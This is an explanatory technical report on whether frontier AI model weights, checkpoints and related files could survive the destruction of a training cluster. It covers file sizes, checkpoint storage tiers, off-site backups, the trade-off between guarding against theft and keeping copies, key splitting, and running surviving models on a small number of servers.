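# What survives when an AI training cluster is destroyed: model weights, checkpoints and the capability they preserve

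## What weights and checkpoints are and how much space they take

A frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, is a set of files that take up a few terabytes. Training it takes thousands of specialized chips, which cost billions of dollars and are housed in a purpose-built site. An attack or a fire can destroy the chips without destroying the model, as long as someone keeps a copy elsewhere. Whether governments could hold back a rival state's AI program by sabotaging its data centers depends partly on how much the rival would lose if the files and the people who know how to use them survived. Estimating that loss requires knowing, among other things, what the files contain, how large they are, and how long they take to copy.

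### Parameters, training and clusters

A language model computes its output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called parameters, and the largest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of them. The full set of parameters, stored as files, is called the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights and the right software can run the model.

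Many of the largest models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word). Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, give a simplified accounting. If a model has N alternative subnetworks, or experts, and a small router picks K of them for each token, then:

- total parameters = always-used parameters + N × parameters per expert
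- active parameters = always-used parameters + K × parameters per expert

The number of active parameters determines how much computation each token requires. The total number determines the size of the file, because the router may pick any expert for the next token, so all of them must be stored. According to its documentation, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a Chinese model with openly released weights, has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, and its router chooses 16 of 896 experts.

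Parameters start out as random numbers, and training gives them useful values. The training program feeds the model a batch of text and compares its prediction of each next token with the real one. It then computes the gradient, which gives the direction to change each parameter to reduce the error, adjusts the parameters slightly, and moves on to new text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team, describes in unusual detail how six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence were trained. The largest has 379 billion parameters, 23.6 billion of them active in its main layers. Its pre-training, the first and longest stage, took 450,000 steps and 15.1 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb puts training at six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per active parameter per token, which gives about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for this run, none of which have to be repeated if the weights survive.

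The chips that do this arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, are called accelerators. A training cluster connects thousands of them with a network fast enough for all of them to work on one model. Each of the K2 Team's servers held eight Nvidia H200 accelerators, with 141 gigabytes (GB) of memory per chip, and could send 3.2 terabits per second to the others. Running a finished model to produce output is called inference, and it needs far less hardware. An owner can also fine-tune a finished model (train it further on a smaller amount of data or tasks) or distill it (train another model, the student, on its outputs).

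During a training run, the software regularly saves a snapshot, called a checkpoint, because hardware breaks. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 54-day stretch of training at Meta with 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected. After each interruption, engineers reload the latest checkpoint and lose only the work done since. Checkpoints also protect a run against the loss of the whole building, if a copy was stored elsewhere beforehand. The run's recovery point is the latest moment from which work can continue using a surviving copy.

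### How many bytes each parameter takes

The size of a weights file is the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. At 16-bit precision, a common choice, each parameter takes 2 bytes, so a model with one trillion parameters takes 2 terabytes (TB). Rounding the parameters to 8 bits reduces this to 1 TB, and rounding them to 4 bits reduces it to 0.5 TB.

A checkpoint that lets a run continue as if it had never stopped is several times larger. It holds the full training state, and most of the extra bulk belongs to the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into changes. Adam, the usual choice, does not apply the gradient directly. For each parameter w it keeps a running average m of recent gradients g, and another, v, of their squares. With the settings the K2 Team used in the stage after pre-training, and leaving out some small corrections, each step does the following:

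- m ← 0.9 m + 0.1 g
- v ← 0.95 v + 0.05 g²
- w ← w − η m / √v

Here η is the learning rate, which sets how far each step goes. Dividing by √v evens out the steps between parameters with large gradients and those with small ones. Each average normally takes 32 bits (4 bytes), as does a high-precision copy of w. Training keeps this copy because a single step changes a parameter very little, and in the 16-bit format most developers use, a change smaller than about one part in 500 is lost to rounding.

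A checkpoint takes 14 bytes per parameter, the figure Han and colleagues give, with 2 for the 16-bit weights, 4 for the high-precision copy and 8 for the two averages. For one trillion parameters, that is 14 TB. *LLMTailor* (2026), a paper on a tool for trimming checkpoints, reports the same ratio, with a checkpoint at least seven times the size of the 16-bit model.

Tao and colleagues measured a checkpoint of their 166.7-billion-parameter model at 1,863 GiB (a GiB is 2³⁰ bytes, about 7 percent more than a gigabyte), or 12 bytes per parameter. Storing the 16-bit weights as well would bring this to 14 bytes, but their software leaves them out and recreates them on loading by rounding the high-precision copy. Everything else a run needs to continue, including its position in the training data, the state of its random-number generators and its step counters, took up about 0.04 GiB. So 12 to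 14 TB is a fair range for the one-trillion-parameter model, and nearly all of it is three or four very long lists of numbers.

Newer optimizers reduce this somewhat. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, the one-trillion-parameter predecessor of Kimi K3, with an optimizer named Muon (Willison, 2025, *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*). Muon keeps one running average for most parameters, while Adam keeps two, so using Muon would reduce the 14 TB to about 10 TB. Storing both of Adam's averages at 16 bits would save the same amount.

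Training at lower precision does not always make checkpoints smaller. Tao and colleagues ran much of their model's arithmetic at 8 bits and gained about 21 percent in speed in one benchmark, but the checkpoint stayed the same size. Their software keeps a 32-bit reference copy of the weights and derives the 8-bit versions from it.

It is less clear how much losing the optimizer state would set a country back than how much space it takes. According to *DataStates-LLM* (2026), another paper on checkpointing software, a successful restart requires optimizer state, and *LLMTailor* warns of large spikes when training resumes without it. Yet the K2 Team deliberately discarded it about halfway through pre-training its largest model. The team kept only the weights, switched to a new mix of data, raised the learning rate from near zero over 1,000 steps, and trained for another 8 trillion tokens. The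 formulas above suggest why this can work. With factors of 0.9 and 0.95, Adam's averages mostly reflect the last 10 or 20 steps, so a run can rebuild them quickly.

### Checking the arithmetic against real files

The K2 Team's largest model has 379.167 billion parameters. At 2 bytes each, they take up 758 GB, the size *K2-Horizon* lists. Kimi K2 has about one trillion parameters, and Willison put its repository at 958.52 GB. That is close to 1 byte per parameter, which is consistent with 8-bit storage.

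The revised version of *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper that compares model designs, describes Kimi K3 as the largest open-weight release at the time. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has the same 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *JFinBench* (2026), a test of financial knowledge. Moonshot AI stores Kimi K3's weights in a 4-bit format, so at half a byte each they would take up 1.4 TB. Willison (2026) reported in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the files on the model-sharing site Hugging Face total 1.56 TB. Most of the difference arises because the format, MXFP4, attaches a shared 8-bit scaling factor to every block of 32 parameters, which brings the total to about 1.49 TB. The remainder is probably parts of the model that Moonshot AI left at higher precision.

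Smaller models show the same slight excess. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists several models in both 16-bit and 8-bit versions, and the 8-bit files are 51 to 56 percent of the size of the 16-bit ones. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B takes up 56.9 GiB in 16-bit form and 29.0 GiB in 8-bit form. Half a byte and one byte per parameter are therefore minimums, and real files are up to about a tenth larger. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that Mistral Large 4, whose weights the French company Mistral released in October 2026, has one trillion parameters, the same number as in the worked example.

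Full checkpoints can also be smaller than the formula predicts. *FlashNext-RL* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on one of Alibaba's Qwen models, reports 923 GB for the checkpoint that resumes training and about 225 GB for the 16-bit weights. The checkpoint is therefore about four times the size of the weights, while Tao and colleagues' accounting would make it six times. The difference probably arises because part of the model stayed frozen during the run, and frozen parameters need no running averages.

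The files of closed models are not available to check, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the parameter counts of their leading models. Outside estimates vary widely. Bojie Li, chief scientist of the startup Pine AI, tried to infer the models' sizes from their knowledge of obscure facts, assuming that a network can store only a limited number of facts per parameter. He asked 89 open models of known size 1,400 questions, fitted a line relating score to the logarithm of parameter count, and used that line to estimate the closed models' sizes. His estimates were 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and 5.3 trillion for Claude Opus 4.6.

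Two critics who sign as Benjamin and Lawrence reran the analysis. They found that the code rounded negative scores up to zero, which inflated small models' scores, and that 131 of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Fixing both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters. They don't claim that this is the true size. They think such a large change discredits the original method, but that the underlying idea is sound. Even in Li's own fit, an error of 0.05 in a score with a maximum of 1 changes the estimated size by a factor of 2.2. Older guesses were lower. Epoch AI's *frontier language models have become much smaller* put GPT-4o at around 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at around 400 billion.

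A model with 1.5 to 9.7 trillion parameters would need 3 to 19 TB for its 16-bit weights, or 21 to 136 TB for a training state of 14 bytes per parameter. Kimi K3 gives a firmer idea of how much space a strong model needs. In Moonshot AI's own comparison, it scored 93.5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, against 92.6 for Claude Fable 5 and 94.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Humanity's Last Exam without tools, a broader test of expert knowledge, it scored 43.5 against Fable 5's 53.3. So in July 2026, 1.56 TB was enough to hold a model that matched the best closed models on some tests and lagged on others.

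### Copying and storing the files

The time to copy a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the link. Two terabytes are 16 trillion bits, so copying them over a link that carries 100 gigabits (Gb) per second takes 160 seconds. The table gives the copying time for each version of the one-trillion-parameter model, assuming that the copy has the whole link to itself and that the disks at both ends keep up. The last column uses 2.3 cents per gigabyte per month, which was for years the US list price of standard storage on Amazon's S3 service. Reading the data back out costs extra.

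| What the owner stores | Size | Copy at 100 Gb/s | Copy at 10 Gb/s | Storage per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, 4-bit | 0.5 TB | 40 seconds | 7 minutes | $12 |
| Weights, 8-bit | 1 TB | 1 min 20 s | 13 minutes | $23 |
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 TB | 2 min 40 s | 27 minutes | $46 |
| Full training state | 14 TB | 18 min 40 s | 3 h 7 min | $322 |

Speeds of this order are realistic inside a cluster. In *FlashNext-RL*, saving the 923 GB checkpoint held up training for 71 seconds. If the whole file reached storage in that time, the rate was about 104 gigabits per second. The speed of transfer to another site depends on the line the owner has leased. Uncertainty about the size of closed models hardly matters for this purpose, because even the highest estimate of GPT-5.5's training state, 136 TB, would take only about three hours to send at 100 gigabits per second.

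Keeping many checkpoints raises storage costs. The K2 Team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps and deleted most of the older ones, usually keeping one per 5,000 steps permanently. Over 450,000 steps, this schedule produces 1,800 checkpoints, of which about 90 are kept. For a one-trillion-parameter model on the same schedule, 90 full training states would fill 1,260 TB and cost about $29,000 a month to store at the price above.

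Storage costs can be a problem for groups with little money. The volunteer project *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit*, which compresses Kimi K3 to about 2.5 bits per parameter, asks for donations because large checkpoints are expensive to host. For a state that has paid billions for a cluster, the cost is negligible. If it has no spare copy of its weights, the reason will be secrecy, security rules or neglect.

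### What the weights file leaves out

A weights file is a list of labeled numbers, and several other things have to survive with it. The smallest is the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens and gives each one a number. The K2 Team's large models have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. For each token, the largest model stores one row of 6,144 parameters for reading it and another for writing it. These rows total 3.08 billion parameters. Without the tokenizer, nobody knows which row belongs to which piece of text. Tokenizer files seldom exceed a few tens of megabytes, so they are easy to save.

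The model code describes how the numbers fit together, including how many layers there are, their order, and what each one computes. For a conventional design, a competent engineer could reconstruct much of it from the labels and shapes in the file. Kimi K3 would be harder because it uses attention mechanisms that Moonshot AI designed. Serving software spreads the model over many chips and handles user requests. There are many copies of open-source versions around the world, while a closed lab's private version exists only where the lab has put it. *K2-Horizon* comes with 17 code repositories covering data preparation, training, evaluation and inference. The K2 Team gives no total size for them, but source code rarely takes more than a few gigabytes.

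Training data takes up more space than weights or checkpoints. The K2 Team's published pre-training data comes to 21.6 TB, about 28 times the size of its largest model's weights and nearly five times that model's training state at 12 bytes per parameter. Copying the data at 100 gigabits per second would take only 29 minutes. Replacing it would take much longer, because about 10 trillion of the tokens are synthetic (written by other models), and producing them again would require a great deal of inference on accelerators, which the state has just lost. The 21.6 TB excludes the data for the later stages of training, for which the team released the programs that generate it.

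Those later stages need more than text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks in a simulated setting, called an environment, and a grader scores the result. The K2 Team trained five specialist versions of its largest model this way, for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions, and then merged them into one. The environments included software sandboxes, a search engine and simulated users. *K2-Horizon* describes the environments and their graders but doesn't give their sizes. Size may also be the wrong measure, because an environment that relies on a live search engine or another company's model stops working when that service does, even if the environment's code survives.

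Experiment records take up little room. Before the main runs, the K2 Team used small-scale experiments to choose learning rates and the mix of data, and it has published the logs of 58 training runs. Such logs record what worked and, just as usefully, what failed. A team that lost them would need accelerators to learn this again.

Outsiders rarely get any of this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. NVIDIA's page on Kimi K3 lists the size and origin of the model's training data as undisclosed. A government that downloads Kimi K3 can run and adapt it but doesn't get the materials used to make it. A state whose own laboratory trained the model starts with all of these materials and, if the cluster is destroyed, keeps whatever was backed up elsewhere. The collections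 behind the strongest closed models are probably larger than the K2 Team's 21.6 TB, which belongs to a model well below the frontier, but their sizes are not public.

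## Where copies are kept and how they can still be lost

Engineers design checkpointing software mainly to cope with machine failures, and published descriptions of these systems contain little about losing a whole building. A laboratory that always has several copies of a run's training state can still lose them all in one strike if it keeps none at another site.

### From accelerator memory to shared storage

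During a run, the newest weights and running averages exist only in the accelerators' memory, split into thousands of pieces, and every step overwrites them. This memory is volatile, so it loses its contents when the power goes off. A run loses all the parameters in that memory each time a failure occurs in the GPU cluster, according to *Fault-Tolerant Hybrid-Parallel Training at Scale with Reliable and Efficient In-memory Checkpointing* (2023).

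The nearest place to keep a copy is host memory, the ordinary memory of the server that houses the accelerators. *MegaScale* (2024) describes training on more than 10,000 GPUs, where each accelerator writes its state to host memory within several seconds and then resumes training. This copy survives if the program crashes but is lost if the server fails.

*Gemini* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2023), a system from Rice University and Amazon unrelated to Google's model of that name, therefore has each server send its state to a partner server as well. The researchers trained a 100-billion-parameter model on 16 servers with eight accelerators each. Each training step took 62 seconds. Copying took less than 3 of those seconds and happened while the network was idle, so it didn't slow training. Fetching a copy back from the partner was just as quick. Recovering from a dead server still took about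 12 minutes, mostly to get a replacement, convert the copies to a loadable format and warm up the program.

Partners protect each other only if they don't fail together. Sixteen servers can be paired in 120 ways, and 8 of those pairs are partners. If two servers fail at once, there is a 6.7 percent chance that they are partners; otherwise a complete copy survives. With three simultaneous failures, the chance that a complete copy survives falls to 80 percent. A strike on the building amounts to all sixteen failing at once, which leaves no complete copy.

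Google used the same idea for Gemini, keeping redundant copies of the model state in memory. Its 2023 technical report says this helped raise the share of time spent on useful training from 85 to 97 percent in its largest job. Google also trained Gemini Ultra across several data centers, with each large group of accelerators working on its own copy of the model. A run with that layout has its weights in more than one building at every step. This is the one case in which copies in memory might survive the destruction of a site, although parts of the optimizer state may exist in only one place.

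Data on a server's own disks survives a power cut but is lost if the server burns. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that engineers at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, save to local disks when debugging and to shared storage for formal runs. Shared storage is a separate system of many storage servers that all the training machines can reach. ByteDance's main one holds hundreds of petabytes and can read or write 10 TB per second. With 2,400 GPUs, the full training state of a 70-billion-parameter model took 21 seconds to save and 72 seconds to load. With 4,800 GPUs, it took 25 seconds to save and 84 seconds to load. New checkpoints go to fast solid-state drives and move to cheaper hard disks after a set time. ByteDance keeps all of them.

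Meta gave a similar account of Llama 3 in 2024. Its storage system had a capacity of 240 petabytes across 7,500 servers and could sustain 2 TB per second. At 14 bytes per parameter, the training state of the 405-billion-parameter version would be 5.7 TB, which would take about three seconds to write at that speed. Despite hundreds of interruptions, Meta kept the run productive more than 90 percent of the time.

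Newer systems combine these places. Han and colleagues keep small, frequent updates in a server's host memory and in a neighboring server's memory, and move complete checkpoints to shared storage in the background. With 20-billion-parameter models on 16 GPUs, recovery took 9 to 10 seconds after a software crash, 18 seconds after the loss of a server, and 24 to 26 seconds after a power failure in the whole rack (the cabinet that holds a group of servers). They put each server's neighbor in the same rack because rack failures are rare and copying between racks would slow the frequent updates.

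These papers call the final storage location "remote", meaning only that the training servers reach it over a network. It could be in the next hall. Wang and colleagues used an Amazon file service, and Han and colleagues used a file system reached over a 400-gigabit network, but neither paper gives the distance to the storage. In the rack test, the power comes back and the same four servers restart, so the test models an electrical fault reasonably well but a missile strike poorly. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, concludes that a run needs both in-memory copies and persistent storage. To survive an attack, a run also needs persistent storage at another site.

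The table lists, in order, the places where copies are kept. The restore times give only a rough scale because they come from models of very different sizes. The last row uses the 14 TB training state of the one-trillion-parameter example.

| Where the copy is | How often the run writes it | Time to restore | Survives loss of the server? | Of the building? | Of the region? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
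| Accelerator memory | Every step | No separate copy | No | No | No |
| Host memory of the same server | Every step or every few steps | 9–10 s (20 billion parameters) | No | No | No |
| Memory of a neighboring server | Every step or every few steps | 18 s (20 billion) | Yes | No | No |
| The server's own disks | Owner's choice | Rarely published | No | No | No |
| The site's shared storage | Minutes to hours | 72–84 s (70 billion) | Yes | Only if it is in another building | No |
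| Storage in another region | Owner's choice, often hours | 19 min to 3 h for the transfer alone | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### How much training a strike can cost

The interval in the last row largely decides how far back the recovery point lies after a strike. Wang and colleagues give a formula for the average time a failure wastes:

average loss = time to complete a copy + half the interval between copies + time to fetch the copy back

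The middle term is half the interval between copies because a failure is equally likely at any point in that interval. For example, the state of a large Microsoft and Nvidia model took 42 minutes to write over a 20-gigabit link. If each copy starts as soon as the previous one finishes, the average loss is 42 + 21 + 42 = 105 minutes.

The third term hardly matters after a strike, because the owner must find another cluster before loading the copy. To estimate the first two for the one-trillion-parameter model, suppose its owner takes a snapshot every 6 hours from midnight and sends each one to another region. At 100 gigabits per second, the 6:00 snapshot arrives at about 6:19. If a strike destroys the cluster at 6:18, the newest complete copy is the one from midnight, and the run loses 6 hours and 18 minutes of training. The loss is at most 6 hours plus the 19 minutes of transfer, and it averages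 about 3 hours and 19 minutes. At 10 gigabits per second, the worst case is just over 9 hours.

A loss of 6 hours and 19 minutes is 0.3 percent of a 90-day run. Sending 14 TB off-site every 6 hours takes an average of 5.2 gigabits per second, which doesn't require an exceptional line. The worst-case loss rises to about 8 percent of the run if a copy is sent off-site only once a week, and to the whole run if none is sent.

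A copy still in transit is unusable because recovery needs all of its pieces. In Han and colleagues' software, each process uploads its piece and then writes a small file to record that it has finished. A coordinator marks the whole checkpoint as valid only once all of these files are present, and a recovering run ignores any checkpoint without that mark. The software also keeps the old set until the new one is complete on every server. Otherwise, a fast server could save its new piece and delete its old one while a slower server was still uploading, and a failure at that moment could leave the owner with parts of two checkpoints and no complete recent one.

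### Why finished models are safer

A finished model doesn't change, so one off-site copy made when training ends stays up to date for as long as the disk lasts, but a copy of an unfinished model is out of date after the next training step.

Companies also copy finished models to every site that serves them, where the weights are loaded into accelerators to answer users. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, run in the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Kimi K3's 1.56 TB would need at least 12 of the 141 GB accelerators described earlier, which means two servers of eight, so a site that devoted 10,000 of these accelerators to the model could hold about 600 copies. Destroying the training cluster would not affect these copies. However, they lack the optimizer state that a full checkpoint includes, and the company may have rounded their weights to 8 or 4 bits to make the model cheaper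 to run.

Once enough people have downloaded a model's openly released weights, no one can destroy every copy. By contrast, a finished model that a laboratory uses only internally may exist at just a few sites, and it may also be the laboratory's most capable.

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It did so because users grow attached to particular models, researchers want to study old ones, and Anthropic considers it possible that models have preferences or interests of their own. The commitment rules out deletion by Anthropic, but it doesn't specify how many copies to keep or how far apart to store them. It also covers only weights, not the training state of an unfinished run.

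### Secrecy against survival

Keeping more copies of the weights also gives thieves more targets. The American research organization RAND (2024) interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government on how to protect model weights from theft. It sorted protective measures into five security levels, from level 1, which should stop amateurs, to level 5, which should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

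RAND's advice on copies gets stricter with each security level. At level 2, the owner keeps weights on servers rather than laptops, and either prevents stray copies or regularly searches its network for them. At level 3, all copies are held in a few centrally managed locations, perhaps one each for training, research and production, and employees can't simply make another. At level 5, weights not in production use sit on a network with no outside connection, and rules stop even authorized people from taking large amounts of data out of the room. RAND's reasoning is that a thief will go for a less secure copy if one exists, so protecting the others doesn't help.

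Some of these measures interfere with backups. One option at level 3 is to limit the data leaving a server that holds the weights to less than 1 percent of their size per year. RAND's example is a limit of 400 kilobytes per hour, at which 1 TB would take about 285 years to transfer. Such a limit blocks backups as well as theft. The owner of a finished model can manage this by making a second copy once, under guard, and locking both away. A training run that sends out 14 TB every six hours needs a permanent exception to the limit, and that exception needs as much protection as the weights.

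RAND's report covers only theft and leaves the availability of weights to others. It doesn't recommend risking the loss of a model, although at level 5 it puts security well ahead of availability. Others have been slow to address availability. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what mattered most. A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI assets ranked first, and special hardware to protect weights ranked eighth. None of the top ten priorities was about spare copies.

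A calculation suggests that preventing theft and preserving at least one copy conflict less than they seem to. Suppose, for illustration, that each site independently has a 2 percent chance of having its copy stolen and a 10 percent chance of being destroyed. With n copies, the chance that at least one is stolen is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, and the chance that all are destroyed is 0.1ⁿ.

| Copies | Chance of theft | Chance of losing every copy |
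|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 10% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 1% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 0.001% |

The second copy removes 9 percentage points of risk and adds 2, while the fourth and fifth together remove a tenth of a point and add almost 4. On these numbers, two or three well-guarded copies are a sensible choice, and they fit within RAND's "small number" of locations. The numbers rest on the weak assumption that each copy's loss is independent of the others. An enemy trying to destroy a program will try to hit every site it knows about, so a copy at a location it doesn't know about is worth more than the table implies, and a third copy at a well-known data center is worth less.

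Laboratories have probably kept more copies of their weights than is ideal for security. In six months, ByteDance's platform recorded 19,844 cases in which an evaluation job loaded a checkpoint and rearranged it for a different set of GPUs. Such jobs can leave copies on machines outside the training cluster. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, Thiergart (2025) said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, and expected laboratories to pull them back into data centers. Removing these copies helps prevent theft, but some of them might have survived the cluster's destruction, so a laboratory that tightens its security needs to replace them with deliberate backups.

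### Encrypted and split copies

Encryption lets the owner keep copies in more places, because a stolen file is useless without the key. The owner needs to keep secret only the 32-byte key, which fits on a slip of paper, instead of terabytes of weights. RAND expects 256-bit encryption of stored weights from level 2 upward.

The model's survival then depends on that 32-byte key. If the key was stored only at the destroyed site, five intact copies on three continents are useless, because nobody can search through 2²⁵⁶ possible keys. Strict security makes this more likely. At level 5, RAND calls for an irrecoverable key policy, which bars any alternative way to gain access or retrieve a key. This makes theft harder, but it also makes an accidental loss permanent. Tamper-resistant hardware of the kind Gekker and colleagues discuss could cause the same problem. If a device never releases its key,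 the owner needs a second device elsewhere with the same key before the first is lost.

A method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 protects a key against both theft and loss. It splits the key so that any combination of a chosen number of pieces restores it, while fewer pieces reveal nothing. In the simplest case, the key is the value at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key. A single point reveals nothing, because lines through it can cross the axis at any value. Curves of higher degree allow other thresholds, such as three pieces out of five. With that threshold, a thief must steal three pieces, and if each holder independently has a 10 percent chance of losing a piece, the chance of losing the key is below 1 percent.

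The owner can also split the weights across three sites, with half of the file at site A, the other half at site B, and a third piece at site C that combines the two halves bit by bit. The pieces from any two sites are enough to rebuild the file, and all three together take up 1.5 times its size, compared with twice its size for two full copies. RAID disk systems use this principle, and *Fault-Tolerant Hybrid-Parallel Training at Scale* applies it to checkpoints in memory. Splitting alone gives little secrecy, because sites A and B each hold half of the weights, and RAND warns that even a quarter of a mixture-of-experts model's weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities. The owner should therefore encrypt the file before splitting it.

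### How backups fail

The most obvious way to lose every copy is to keep them all in one location. Two copies in different buildings on one campus survive a fire in either building but may not survive an attack on the campus or its power supply. The keys, tokenizer, code and records needed to use the weights can be lost in the same way.

Copies kept far apart can still be lost together if they depend on one account. In May 2024, a configuration error at Google Cloud deleted the account of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund. UniSuper had duplicated its systems in two regions, but the deletion removed both. The fund recovered because it also had backups with another provider. When the same credentials can be used to delete every copy, one mistake or malicious act can destroy them all. A backup under separate control, or on media that nobody can overwrite, doesn't have this weakness.

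Copies can also be corrupted without anyone noticing. Software can detect bits that changed in storage or on the way there by using checksums, short numbers computed from a file's contents. But if a faulty chip produced wrong values before the save, the checksum matches those values and doesn't reveal the error. In its 2023 report on Gemini, Google expected such errors to affect training every week or two, and Meta attributed 6 of Llama 3's 419 unexpected interruptions to them. If the damage goes unnoticed for long enough, bad copies replace the good ones at every site. Recovery then depends on a checkpoint saved before the damage, which is a practical reason to keep every checkpoint, as ByteDance does, or at least one every few thousand steps, as the K2 Team did.

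Finally, some backups turn out not to exist when someone needs them. In January 2017, after an engineer accidentally deleted its main database, GitLab, a company that hosts software code, discovered that its regular backups had been failing. The cause was a mismatch between software versions, and the mail system had rejected the warnings. GitLab recovered from a copy that an engineer had made for another purpose about six hours earlier, but lost the data entered since. Wan and colleagues monitor their system for related faults, including failed uploads and full storage.

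Routine restarts test the nearby copies of a training run. Over the same six months, ByteDance's platform restarted pre-training jobs 1,870 times with a changed arrangement of GPUs, so its engineers would soon have noticed a checkpoint that didn't load. Off-site copies aren't used this way, so to test one properly a laboratory has to bring it back, decrypt it with the spare key, and load it on a different and probably smaller cluster. Wan and colleagues' software loaded a checkpoint from 4,800 GPUs onto 2,400 in just under two minutes. The whole test still takes accelerators away from training for a while, and a laboratory racing its competitors may keep putting it off.

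## Running a surviving model on other hardware

The owner of a surviving copy of the weights has to load it onto working accelerators to use it, and one server can be enough. The number of accelerators left determines how many instances the owner can run at once (an instance is a running copy of the model, working on its own task), but it has little effect on how capable each instance is.

### What inference needs

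The accelerators must hold the weights in memory, and they need more memory for each conversation. To choose the next token, a model compares the current token with the earlier ones, using numbers called keys and values that it has computed for each token. Serving software stores them in a KV cache so that the chips don't have to recompute them for every new token.

The cache grows with the length of the text. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* gives the example of Kimi K2.6, a later version of Kimi K2 with the same one trillion parameters, whose cache takes up about 280 MB for a conversation of 8,000 tokens. At that rate, 128,000 tokens take up about 4.5 GB, and an agent (a model that uses tools to work through a long task in many steps) can easily accumulate that much text. Kimi K2.6 compresses its cache, and models that don't can need several times more memory.

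Running the model requires comparatively little arithmetic. Each active parameter takes one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP, a third of what training takes. Kimi K2.6 has 32 billion active parameters, so it needs about 64 billion FLOP per token, plus some for the comparisons with earlier text. A current Nvidia chip can perform about 4.5 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, enough in theory for about 70,000 tokens per second.

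Chips rarely get near that figure when a model is writing, because it writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips must read the weights and the KV cache from memory again. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read this data, therefore limits how fast the model writes. Arithmetic is the limit when the model reads a prompt, because it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. *RPU* (2026), which proposes a chip designed around the limits of memory bandwidth, describes bandwidth as a growing bottleneck, particularly for models that reason at length before answering.

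Serving many conversations together recovers much of the loss, because one pass through the weights can produce a token for each of them. In simplified form:

time per step = (size of weights + conversations × cache per conversation) / memory bandwidth

Epoch AI applies this to a rack of 72 Nvidia accelerators that together read 576 TB per second. With 4-bit weights, writing 1,000 tokens takes at least 0.87 seconds in one conversation and about 1.3 seconds in 870 at once. Because running all 870 takes only about 50% longer than running one, a few accelerators can support hundreds of instances if there is enough work to keep them busy.

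### The smallest server that works

At 8 bits per parameter, a one-trillion-parameter model takes up 1 TB. A server with eight 192 GB accelerators has 1,536 GB of memory, so it can run the model with about 536 GB to spare. That is enough for about 1,900 simultaneous conversations of 8,000 tokens or 119 of 128,000 tokens, though somewhat fewer in practice because the serving software also needs memory.

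The formula also gives a rough speed. Suppose the server handles 500 conversations of about 8,000 tokens each. At each step it reads 1,000 GB of weights and 140 GB of cache. Eight accelerators of the kind in Epoch AI's rack read 64 TB per second, so a step takes 18 milliseconds in theory. But when Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, it found that the runs achieved about 30 percent of the theoretical bandwidth and lost another 5 milliseconds per step. With those corrections, a step takes 64 milliseconds, and the server generates about 7,800 tokens per second, or 16 per conversation.

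Speculative decoding can roughly triple this. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model still determines which tokens are accepted, so a correct implementation doesn't reduce quality.

Some models need more than one server. Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 TB, slightly more than the memory of a server with eight 192 GB chips, though it fits on eight of Nvidia's newer 288 GB chips. A model with 9.7 trillion parameters, the highest estimate for GPT-5.5, would need seven servers with eight 192 GB chips each if stored at 8 bits per parameter.

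A model split between servers can run on a much slower network than training needs. If one server holds the first half of the layers and another holds the second half, only the output of the middle layer passes between them. In the K2 Team's largest model, that output is 6,144 numbers, or about 12 kilobytes per token. At 7,800 tokens per second, the traffic is below 1 gigabit per second, while each of the team's training servers could send 3.2 terabits per second. Separate running copies of the model don't need to exchange any data. The owner can therefore spread servers across ordinary buildings, which isn't possible for a large training run. A server of this type draws up to about 14 kilowatts, so 100 of them need up to about 1.4 megawatts, plus cooling.

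### From one server to 10,000

The best public figures from a live service come from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in early 2025 described a day of running its 671-billion-parameter models. It used an average of 227 servers, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips, and produced 168 billion output tokens in 24 hours, or about 8,600 output tokens per second per server, counting the servers that only read prompts. Each model was slightly too large to fit on one server, so DeepSeek spread it over many.

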